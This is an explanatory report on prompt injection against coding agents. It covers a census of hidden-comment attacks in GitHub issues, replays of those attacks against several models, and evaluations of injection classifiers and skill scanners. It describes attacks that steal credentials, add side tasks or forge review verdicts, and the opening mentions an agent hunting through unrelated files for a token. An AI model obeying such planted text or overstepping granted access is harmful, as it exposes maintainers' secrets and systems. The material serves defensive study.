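The objection explains only part of what happened at PocketOS. The token was too powerful, and Railway deleted the volume without a delay. But Crane had not given that token to the agent for this task. Companies frequently leave credentials in odd places, and this often does no harm because employees don't search unrelated files for a way round a login problem. This carelessness becomes a much more pressing risk when an agent does search those files.

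Access control helps least when the agent misuses a permission that the user legitimately holds. An engineer's agent may need to use the engineer's GitHub token and to send files to the company's cluster, and access control that allows both won't stop it from uploading the token to the cluster. A narrowly scoped, short-lived token would reduce the damage. In the branch example, the server could protect important branches from deletion. But engineers do delete old remote branches, and a rule that stopped the agent from deleting them would also stop it when the engineer wanted them deleted.

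## How often GitHub text attacks coding agents

The attack on Cline began with a stranger's bug report, but OWASP's figures don't show how many other bug reports contain instructions meant for an agent. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments, plus two million README files, for text that agents can see but people can't. They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one in 3.3 million items, and four more in READMEs.

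They used language models to flag suspicious text, then read the flagged text by hand. The study therefore tests detection as well as counting attacks, on data where attacks are as rare as they are in practice.

### Text that only the agent reads

GitHub users write in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub turns into a formatted page. Markdown can include HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page. Projects mostly use these comments for legitimate purposes, such as telling contributors what to write under each heading of a form. But most agents receive the raw text, including the comments, so a maintainer's agent can read text in a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see.

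In July 2026, someone filed a report about a crash in Google's Gemini CLI and hid instructions in it for the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate reports. The instructions were to expose the access token the agent was running with, and a maintainer looking at the page would have seen only an ordinary crash report.

Most of the data comes from a complete crawl of the 95 million public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million items, which include comments, come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025. The archive has become incomplete, with only about 2% of the crawl's issue volume in August 2026, so the study has only a sparse sample of comments.

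### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

In the first step, a program that used no language model extracted the HTML comments, then discarded the markers that GitHub apps routinely leave behind and anything from known bot accounts. About 4.9 million items, or 3.4% of the collection, still had hidden text. The program handled about 4,300 items a second, so one laptop could process the whole collection in roughly nine hours.

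A small, fast model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, then checked the title and hidden text of each of these. Nakibly and Babo instructed it to flag any uncertain case, and it flagged 34,448 items. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra, rechecked those with more context, including the repository's name and a list of typical false alarms, and kept 13,141. Because the text could manipulate the models, Nakibly and Babo marked it as data and told both models never to follow any instructions in it.

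When a project has a template for bug reports, GitHub copies it into every new report, including any hidden notes. A note asking agents to identify themselves then looks as if each contributor had planted it. To find such cases, Nakibly and Babo next compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. Of the 13,141 items, 7,890 contained only template text.

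Finally, reviewers read each of the remaining 5,251 items on GitHub, along with the repository and sometimes its code. They called a text an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party. They could not judge this from the wording alone, because an instruction to skip an issue is configuration when a project gives it to its own agent but may be an attack when an outsider writes it. They excluded tests that people ran on their own agents and harmless probes that were clearly labelled. They still counted probes that claimed to be tests but asked an agent to run commands, since a real attacker could make the same claim. A second reviewer independently relabelled a sample of 243 items, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled disagreements by discussion.

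In this table, the last column divides the items left after each step by the 43 attacks.

| Step | Items left | Items per validated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 142,716,078 | 3,319,000 |
| Hidden-text detection | 4,902,477 | 114,000 |
| First model | 34,448 | 801 |
| Second model | 13,141 | 306 |
| Template check | 5,251 | 122 |
| Manual review | 2,281 | 53 |

The hidden-text step made attacks 29 times as common among the remaining items, without any judgement about what a text meant. The models narrowed the pool much further, but reviewers never saw the attacks that either model dropped, so the number of those attacks is unknown.

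READMEs went through a similar process with a single model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged text in 1,864 repositories, but 94% of those contained nothing aimed at agents. Reviewers confirmed findings in 107 repositories, including four attacks, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. A further scan of 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories found no attacks. This makes sense because a project's own maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there usually means that maintainers are attacking their own users. With issues, visitors can write the text that maintainers' agents read.

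### The 43 attacks

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal credentials from the agent's environment, as in the Gemini CLI report. Another 16 tried to make the agent do an extra task for the attacker. In one, a feature request for a small chat bot contained a hidden instruction for the owner's coding agent to add a secret reward for the requester. The other eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example with a fake internal note that a report had already passed review.

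Attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases they addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and in 17 of those it was a triage agent like Cline's. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have learned by reading the project's workflow files.

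The total depends on debatable choices about what to count. A single account filed 11 of the side-job attacks, all on one day and in its own repositories. These were bait that asked any agent working on them to star the account's projects and follow it. Counting them as one attack would reduce the total to 33, or one in 4.3 million items. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to show that an exploit works. The attackers may have been bounty hunters, as Bargury suspects of the Cline attacker. Nakibly and Babo count these six because such services can also receive real secrets.

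Other limits push the count down, so 43 is best read as a minimum for public GitHub. The census excludes visible text, so it would have missed the attack on Cline, where the instruction was in the issue's title. It also leaves out private repositories, commit messages, source code and the instruction files that agents read at the start of a task. In issues and comments, the program looked only for HTML comments, not rarer tricks such as invisible characters, although 105 of the 107 README findings used HTML comments.

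Both researchers work for Radware, a security vendor, so they have some reason to make the threat look large, but they report that attacks are rare. They have released their tool and every finding so that others can check the labels.

Attacks tend to stay online once posted. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that later searches old issues could still read it. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item containing the attack.

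### What the other hidden text was for

Attacks made up 2% of the 2,281 findings. Two-thirds (1,519) were text that projects used to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent that picks up a task posts a hidden comment claiming it, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that claimed the task first takes it. The hidden comments let agents share information without cluttering the page for people.

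Another 374 findings were text that steered what an agent writes. Many were settings for a team's AI reviewer, and 43 were requests for reviews in Japanese. A few were promotional, such as an instruction to put a project's header on files in other people's projects. The remaining 345 findings were defensive. Most were instructions for contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a person to fill in, or to state which model they were. About 4% were traps that only an agent would see and obey, such as a request to put robot emojis in the title.

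Coordination between agents appeared in new issues and pull requests at five times the rate in September 2026 as in June, while attacks showed no clear trend. This coordination creates a new weakness, because anyone who can comment can type the markers that agents use to coordinate. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy one of these, but they did not test whether the agents and scripts that read the markers check who posted them.

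### Why discussing injection sets off detectors

Before searching for hidden text, Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 phrases typical of injections and matched them against a month of GitHub text. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives.

Fifty-three of the false matches were ordinary English that happened to contain a listed phrase. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions quoting an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or cleans up injections. The rest included checklists, games and notices against AI. (Nakibly and Babo later describe all 116 as people discussing, quoting or testing injection, but by their own breakdown only 41 clearly were.)

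People who report an injection flaw usually have to quote the injected text, so a detector that searches for the attack's wording will also flag their reports. A human reader can tell from the quotation marks, a heading such as "steps to reproduce" and a polite request for a fix that nobody is giving an order, but keyword matching ignores this context. GitHub has an unusual amount of this material because its users include the developers who build and test agents.

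In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) examined a simple detector that scores a text by its words. Several words made it more likely to label a text an injection, including "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". Words about overriding instructions also appeared in 23% of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics. When a user asked for help writing a system prompt that would *resist* hijacking, the detector gave the request an 85% probability of being an injection. Shire and Kim could inspect only this simple detector, and more advanced ones may not rely on single words in this way.

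Google also found that most matches for known injection patterns on the open web were harmless, many of them in research papers and security articles. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, matched a similar list of phrases against 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43%) as injections. The equivalent figure on GitHub was 7 of 123 (6%). The comparison is loose, partly because Khodayari and colleagues count stock phrases that website owners often plant to annoy AI crawlers.

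A language model can use context that a keyword list can't, but only if that context is in its input. The two models in the census received the title, the hidden text and a rough indication of who the author was, but not the visible report around the hidden text. Of the items that the second model wrongly labelled as attacks, 101 were notes from projects to their own agents. These notes did give orders to an AI, but they were harmless because of who wrote them and for whom.

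### The base rate on real data

After the template check, 1,019 items carried the second model's "attack" label. Reviewers confirmed 32 of them as attacks, a precision of 3%. Another 157 were hidden text with one of the other three uses, and 830 were not findings. The 3% figure is a fair measure of how often the label pointed to an attack on someone else, but it may slightly understate how well the model recognises injections, because some of the 830 may have contained real injections that the rules excluded, such as owners testing their own agents.

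The model also mislabelled 11 of the 43 validated attacks as text that steers what an agent writes. A team that investigated only items labelled "attack" would have missed about a quarter of the known attacks, as well as any attacks the models had discarded earlier.

The pipeline wrongly labeled 987 of 142.7 million items as attacks, or about one in 145,000. Few detectors have a false-alarm rate close to that low. But attacks were even rarer than false alarms, at one in 3.3 million items, so false alarms outnumbered correct ones by about 31 to 1.

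Suppose instead that a detector catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the example used earlier to explain precision. The base rate is 43 ÷ 142,716,078, or about 0.0000003. The formula gives:

precision = (1 × 0.0000003) ÷ [(1 × 0.0000003) + (0.001 × 0.9999997)] ≈ 0.0003

The detector would raise about 143,000 false alarms for 43 attacks, so only 0.03% of its alerts would be correct. Spending a minute on each alert would take around 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could raise no more than 43 false alarms in the entire collection.

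Developers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are far more common than on GitHub. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of compromise in an agent's recorded actions. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. They then calculated how rarer attacks would affect one of their own detectors, which caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 7.6% of its alerts would be right, and with attacks in 0.1%, only 0.4% would be. Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for a detector of injected text. When one item in ten was an injection, 89% of its alerts were right, compared with 7% when one in 1,000 was. Hidden attacks on GitHub are about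 3,300 times rarer than one in 1,000.

A single small project that receives 1,000 issues and pull requests a year would get about one false alarm a year from the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. At the average rate in the census, it would receive a hidden attack about once every 3,300 years.

Attacks were much more frequent on Gemini CLI, where the census found four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and about 7,300 numbers separate the first attack from the last. The same detector would have raised about seven false alarms in that span, so if it caught all four attacks, more than a third of its alerts would have been right. This somewhat overstates the detector's accuracy, because the span begins and ends with an attack, and because a project that builds an AI agent probably receives more reports *about* injection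 than most, which could trigger more false alarms. Still, a detector could be worth running on a project that attackers have singled out, even if it would be useless across GitHub as a whole.

The number of false alarms a project can tolerate also depends on what happens after an alert. It can tolerate many if each one only hides a comment from a triage agent, since that does little harm, but it will soon switch off a detector whose false alarms wake an engineer at night.

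### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attempts from the census against five models to find out whether any might succeed, without touching a live project. Each model was given the role of the agent the attack targeted, such as a triage agent or a coding agent assigned to the issue. It could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were dummies that only recorded the request. Each model received the text of every attempt twice, once raw and once with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total. A response counted as following the attack only if the same model did not do the same thing when the comments were removed.

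Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra never carried out an attack. The fifth model, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. These were four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. It did not act on any of the 11 copies of the bait issue, so counting the copies as one attack would raise its rate to 24%. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against triage agents. A small, cheap model is a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue, and attackers put most of their text in issues.

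The same model had done the first round of screening in the census. It had flagged all 43 attacks, since only text it flagged went on to the reviewers. When it processed the same text while working as an agent, it pointed out the injection three times and obeyed it eight times. The two roles had different prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model can obey an instruction it would have flagged if asked to look for injections. This supports screening text in a separate step, even with a model no stronger than the agent's own.

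Among the stronger models, Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 raw runs and Sonnet in 16. This stops the attack but leaves the bug report unsorted. In a few runs they gave no answer even with the hidden text removed, apparently because of something in the visible report. Sonnet did better in 24 runs, where it pointed out the injection and often still sorted the report.

Even if the attacks were independent of one another, a model that resisted all 43 in single attempts could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. Nakibly and Babo also judged longer attacks on their first step alone, and the prompts in their replay only approximated those of the real projects. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of which attacks people attempt than of how often those attacks succeed. The framework in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) is more realistic because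 it runs attacks through real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories.

No model carried out any of the attacks once the HTML comments were removed. Removing them requires no classifier or threshold tuning. According to *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub already removes them for its own Copilot cloud agent, and also never shows the agent any comments from people without write access to the repository. But removing every HTML comment would also delete the notes that projects write for their own agents, and these notes far outnumber the attacks. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps its own.

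Neither kind of filter would have stopped the attack on Cline, because its instruction was in plain sight.

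## Injection classifiers sold as guardrails

Unlike a filter that removes hidden comments, an injection classifier can also check visible text, such as the issue title used against Cline. Vendors sell these classifiers as guardrails, a loose term for software that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. Well-known examples are Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Lakera Guard, which the security company Check Point now sells under its own name.

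Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found that Prompt Shields and Lakera Guard missed 29% to 64% of attacks, depending on the product and the test data. But the study used chat prompts, and none of the three makers documents an error rate for bug reports, source code or other repository content.

### From text to a score

Prompt Guard 2 is the easiest of the three to examine, because Meta has released the model itself. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Meta trained it on harmless text and known attacks, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. It scores new text from 0 to 1 for how malicious the text looks, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as an attack. The model can't write text or call tools, so a planted instruction might get a wrongly low score but can't make the model do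 anything else.

Lowering a classifier's detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) measured this trade-off in *Gate AI* by testing their own detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts. With the threshold set for a 1.0% false-alarm rate, Gate missed 4.6% of attacks. With a lower threshold, it missed 1.1% of attacks but flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this detector has a 1% false-alarm rate or that it catches 99% of attacks, but no single threshold achieves both.

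Check Point lets customers choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses. Check Point's *Policies* describes four sensitivity levels, from L1 ("Lenient"), with few or no false alarms, to L4 ("Paranoid"), with few or no misses. L4 is the default, and Check Point warns that customers need to configure the product to avoid a high false-alarm rate. Check Point doesn't give percentages for false alarms or misses at any level.

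Long inputs also raise the chance of a false alarm. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer inputs and scanning each segment. A tool output of 10,000 tokens makes 20 segments. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and one flag blocks the whole output, it will block about 18% of harmless outputs of that length, assuming independent errors. Coding agents often read log files much longer than that.

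### What the makers claim

Microsoft says Prompt Shields detects user prompt attacks, in which the user tries to get round the system's rules, and document attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in material such as an email or web page. It looks for document attacks in the user's input and in tool responses, where a coding agent would receive a stranger's bug report. The attacks it is meant to recognise include attempts to steal data, gain extra privileges and spread malware.

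Prompt Shields returns a yes or no, and Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates. Customers who get too many false alarms can log detections instead of blocking them, or exempt trusted sources from scanning. An exemption would be risky on GitHub, where a trusted project's pages also contain text from strangers. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, which includes Prompt Shields, states that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" and tells customers to test on their own data. The note is about hate speech and other harmful content, but the same reasoning applies to injections.

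Meta says Prompt Guard 2 detects both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's safety training. But Meta defines a text as malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". The narrower definition probably reduces false alarms on READMEs, which are full of legitimate instructions, but it also excludes some of the attacks that matter most to coding agents. The title in the Cline attack made installing a package look like part of the job, which doesn't require overriding any instructions. Prompt Guard 2 might still flag it, but could also miss it while working as designed.

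Of the three makers, only Meta includes detection rates in its documentation. On a private set of English jailbreaks, whose size Meta doesn't give, the 86M version caught 97.5% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. In Meta's test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, it prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. AgentDojo is closer to a coding agent's work than a set of jailbreaks is, but its tasks involve things like email and banking, not repositories.

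Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* claims the widest coverage for Lakera Guard, now called AI Guardrails. It says the product detects attacks in user prompts, reference materials, tool responses and tool descriptions, in more than 100 languages. Tool descriptions matter because an MCP server can carry planted instructions in them. The product has a separate detector for dangerous actions outside an agent's mandate. Check Point gives no error rates for any of this. It updates its hosted models daily and calibrates them to each customer's application, so outside measurements may soon be out of date.

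Lakera has advertised a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, but Goehausen and Sousa traced the figure to an internal test, the Challenging Moderation Benchmark, with the model tuned for each customer. Lakera says the benchmark tests its content moderation model, so the figure is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate for prompt injection detection.

### Tests by vendors

Lakera also created the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a benchmark of 3,007 English inputs, including known injections, real chat messages, public documents and harmless text that resembles an injection. The last group is valuable because such text set off many false alarms on GitHub. PINT has no category for source code or bug reports.

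Lakera keeps the dataset private so that nobody can train a detector on it, and promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on the dataset's inputs. But some of the attacks in the dataset come from Lakera's private database. Lakera Guard may have learned from very similar attacks that its competitors have never seen, which would give it an advantage even if Lakera keeps its promise.

Alice, which sells a competing guardrail, tested six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) reports that Alice's own product came first, missing 17.4% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Prompt Guard 2 missed 48.9%, and a product listed only as "Azure", presumably Prompt Shields, missed 72.7%.

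Meta and Alice got very different results for Prompt Guard 2, but their tests measured different things. Alice counted prompts that produce hate speech or misinformation as injections, even if they didn't try to override earlier instructions. Johnston doesn't say which version of Prompt Guard 2 Alice used, or at what threshold.

Alice's 89% precision also depends on the share of attacks in its test data. The published rates imply that about 35% of the prompts were attacks. If one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.5%.

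Some vendors publish even less, giving only a single score that doesn't show how many attacks a product missed or how much harmless text it flagged. StackOne's *The Leading Prompt Injection Defense* shows a September 2026 comparison in which StackOne's product scores 87.8 and Lakera Guard 79.4. The top score, 98.4, went to a product from the team that maintains the benchmark, and that team reported the result itself.

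### Tests by outsiders

Palit and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, had no product to sell. They found 13 guardrail products in the summer of 2024, nine closed and four open-source, but could test only seven because most owners of closed products didn't take part. Lakera gave them free access. Their text counts four closed products among those tested, but their results cover three. We don't know whether the untested products would have done better or worse.

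The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious, for four imagined applications, including a translator and a financial assistant. They ran the prompts with and without each application's instructions. They also used 662 prompts, 263 of them malicious, from a public dataset by the company deepset.

The table shows the published error rates for the three guardrails.

| Test | Product | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
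|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, private jailbreak set | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.5% | 1% |
| Johnston, over 28,000 prompts | Prompt Guard 2 | 48.9% | 7.0% |
| Johnston, over 28,000 prompts | "Azure" | 72.7% | 2.8% |
| Palit and Woods, 500 prompts alone | Prompt Shields | 63.6% | 6.6% |
| Palit and Woods, 500 prompts alone | Lakera Guard | 49.9% | 5.7% |
| Palit and Woods, 500 prompts with instructions | Prompt Shields | 52.0% | 7.4% |
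| Palit and Woods, 500 prompts with instructions | Lakera Guard | 29.1% | 14.0% |
| Palit and Woods, 662 deepset prompts | Prompt Shields | 61.1% | 0% |
| Palit and Woods, 662 deepset prompts | Lakera Guard | 29.3% | 0.7% |

Only 121 of the 500 prompts were harmless, so Lakera Guard's 5.7% false-alarm rate means seven prompts were wrongly flagged, and Prompt Shields' 6.6% means eight. Attaching the application's instructions helped Lakera Guard catch more attacks but raised its false alarms from seven to 17. A customer's results may therefore depend on how much surrounding text they send.

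Prompt Shields raised no false alarms on deepset's 399 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. That is more than seven times the rate that would have produced 143,000 false alarms in the GitHub census.

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, tested ten open classifiers on attacks closer to what an agent reads. The attacks were instructions planted in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables, and the harmless examples were 11,248 chat prompts. The test did not include any of the three guardrails above.

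A classifier called PIGuard did best overall, catching 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% in tables. Mozilla.ai published only precision and recall, which imply that PIGuard also flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts, although Mozilla.ai concluded that it was effective and let harmless prompts through. An agent that lost a quarter of its harmless inputs would be close to useless. Another classifier, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% in tables, so a good result on one kind of document may not carry over to another.

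Mozilla.ai also asked two general-purpose judge models to spot faulty tool calls, such as calls irrelevant to the user's request. This task is closer to catching an agent's own mistakes than to detecting injections, and neither model was built for it. The better model, given worked examples, caught 52% of the faulty calls, and its verdicts often changed when Mozilla.ai repeated the test.

### How a good figure can mislead

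Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that vendors routinely claim 95% to 98% accuracy. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits if buyers distrust such claims, but accuracy is a poor measure. In Palit and Woods's set of 500 prompts, 75.8% were malicious, so a program that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8% accurate. Every guardrail they tested on that set was less accurate, although most would be far more useful.

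**Tuning the threshold to each dataset.** A tester who knows the right answers can choose the best threshold for each dataset, but a customer usually has to choose one threshold before knowing which attacks will arrive. Goehausen and Sousa criticise tuning the threshold to each dataset and use a single threshold for their main results. On ILION-Bench, a set of 400 prompts, Gate's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.6% at that common threshold, below the 80.9% published for Lakera Guard. When they adjusted Gate's threshold to match Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate, Gate's score rose to 83.9%.

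Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is reasonable, especially since Lakera Guard flagged 29.5% of harmless prompts. But Goehausen and Sousa chose Gate's new threshold using the same prompts they scored it on, which they admit slightly inflates the result. And for competitors other than Lakera Guard, their main table includes a matched comparison only if the new threshold improves Gate's score. They have an interest in Gate doing well, so their criticism of other tests is more useful than their rankings.

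A high recall means little without the detector's operating point, which is the threshold it uses and the error rates that result. In Alice's test, deepset's open-source classifier had the highest recall of the six detectors, at 95.5%, but it also flagged 77% of harmless prompts. Goehausen and Sousa found that competitors published the false-alarm rate less often than any other common measure. On three datasets, Goehausen and Sousa had no false-alarm rate for Lakera Guard, so they compared it with Gate at an assumed rate of 1%.

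A classifier can also score well on a measure that covers every threshold, yet miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. One such measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Meta reports an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the second, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the first caught only 21.2% of attacks, while the second caught 97.5%.

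Palit and Woods noticed that the guardrails did better on deepset's public prompts than on the researchers' own prompts. They suggest that deepset's attacks were simpler or that vendors had trained on them. Goehausen and Sousa think several popular test sets have "almost certainly" ended up in the training data of the models that detectors are built on.

Gate has a more direct advantage, because it was trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts. Goehausen and Sousa pooled 16 public datasets, trained Gate on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every prompt. Many of the competitors' scores come from finished products that may not have been trained on these sources. Goehausen and Sousa also left one dataset out of training at a time, which better tests how Gate would handle unfamiliar attacks. Gate did much worse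 than its average when ILION-Bench was left out.

All the attacks in Mozilla.ai's test were in emails or tables, and all the harmless examples were chat prompts. A classifier that flagged every email and table would have scored perfectly, but it would also block all of an agent's ordinary email. The test can't measure how often a classifier would flag harmless emails, let alone harmless repository text such as bug reports.

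Repository text is probably harder for classifiers to judge than chat, as the 3% precision in the GitHub census suggests. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their data contains few attacks aimed at running code and none that are stored until a later request, and that the documents they tested rarely exceed about eight kilobytes. These gaps matter for coding agents, which run code, search old issues and read long files.

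Almost all these benchmarks use fixed attacks. However, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a synthesis of 78 studies, concludes that attack success rates against leading defences rise above 85% when attackers adapt to those defences.

### One layer among several

The makers present a classifier as only part of a defence. Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 an "additional layer of defense" and warns that attackers may find ways round it. Microsoft offers an optional extra, Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy before the model reads them. Anthropic combines an injection probe with a permission checker in Claude Code. Even Mindgard considers guardrails a valuable layer when buyers choose and test them carefully.

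An imperfect classifier can still be useful alongside a model's own safety training. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, the weakest model carried out 19% of them. A classifier that stopped half of the attacks at random would reduce that to less than 10%. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first Prompt Guard, argues that combining a classifier with safety training can do better than this, because less motivated attackers tend to use common phrases that are easy to detect, and the elaborate prompts that defeat safety training tend to be easier for a classifier to spot.

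The argument is weaker for instructions that look like ordinary work. They may get past both the classifier and the model because nothing in the text looks like an attack. Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time Khan tried a title similar to the one used against Cline, and a classifier trained on explicit attempts to override instructions could easily have missed that title too. In that case the second layer adds little, and safety depends on what the agent has permission to do.

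Each extra layer can also block harmless work. Customers can measure this before they commit, because both Prompt Shields and AI Guardrails can record detections without blocking anything. A team could run either tool on its issues and tool outputs for a few weeks and count the false alarms. This won't measure the miss rate, because missed attacks leave no alert. To estimate the miss rate, the team would have to plant harmless test instructions in realistic bug reports and see how many the classifier catches.

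## Scanners for agent skills and MCP servers

A scanner checks a skill or an MCP server before a developer installs it, so it can take longer than an injection classifier, which runs while the agent works. It can examine scripts as well as text. Skill registries often scan their listings and show users the results.

Those results are hard to rely on. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed. Its three scanners give conflicting results for more than a third of its skills. In an independent comparison of six scanners, the best one missed 7% of malicious skills and flagged about one in 16 harmless ones. That is a high false-alarm rate for a registry where harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones.

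### What scanners examine

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. An agent keeps the names and descriptions of its installed skills in its prompt and loads the full instructions when a task requires them. It then follows those instructions with whatever permissions the user has given it.

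Attackers can hide malicious behaviour in a skill's scripts or in its instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for summarising data files whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent does the uploading. Attackers can also hide instructions in the tool descriptions of MCP servers, and a malicious description can change how the agent uses a trusted tool from another server.

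Scanners use three main methods, often in combination.

**Signature matching** compares files with known malware. VirusTotal collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus engines and website reputation services. It is good at recognising programs that someone has already reported, but it was not built to judge whether an English sentence would lead an agent to do harm.

**Static analysis** examines code and text without running anything. A simple rule might look for a command that downloads and runs a program. More advanced tools trace data through a script, for example from a password file to a network request. They can catch new malware that behaves in a familiar way, but they can't determine whether the user wants that behaviour. A backup skill legitimately reads private files and sends them elsewhere.

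**Model-based review** gives the skill to a language model, which can compare its stated purpose with its contents. The verdict depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues found that, on one set of skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector both start with static rules and can then use a model. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity ratings, but it can't remove static findings, including false alarms. SkillSpector's model reviews all the findings and keeps only those it confirms, which removes false alarms but can also discard findings of real attacks.

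The scanner then turns its findings into a verdict. Cisco's scanner blocks a skill if any finding is rated high or critical, while SkillSpector adds up severity scores and blocks the skill if the total exceeds a threshold. A scanner can therefore detect an attack but still pass the skill because it rated the attack's severity too low, and Yang and colleagues found several such misses. Many false alarms occurred because scanners flagged sensitive operations, such as reading a credential, without checking whether the skill needed them.

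### Three scanners on ClawHub

In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub. The registry was growing too fast for people to check it by hand. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that it nearly doubled in the 91 days to 22 June, reaching 65,175 listings, and that 78% of those listings had no stars or comments.

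ClawHub scans its listings with VirusTotal, a static scanner and a model-based scanner. A study published in September 2026 found that the model-based scanner returned a usable result for 99.4% of listings, the static scanner for 97.8% and VirusTotal for 97.2%. These figures don't measure how much of each skill the scanners examined.

All three scanners covered 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, or 39%, but all three flagged only 446. The model-based scanner was the only one to flag 15,874, about two-thirds of the flagged listings. Flagged skills were rarely rated malicious. The model-based scanner rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

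Scanners also disagree about skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33 by all five.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two scanners check the same 100 skills. Scanner A flags 20, scanner B flags 10, and six skills are in both groups. *Jaccard overlap* divides the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged:

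Jaccard = 6 ÷ (20 + 10 − 6) = 0.25

This measure ignores the 76 skills that both scanners passed. Counting those as well, the scanners agree on 82 of the 100 skills, which sounds much better. But two scanners that each pass most skills will often agree by luck. If A and B flagged skills at random at these rates, both would flag 2% and both would pass 72%, so they would agree 74% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the scanners fill:

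kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.31

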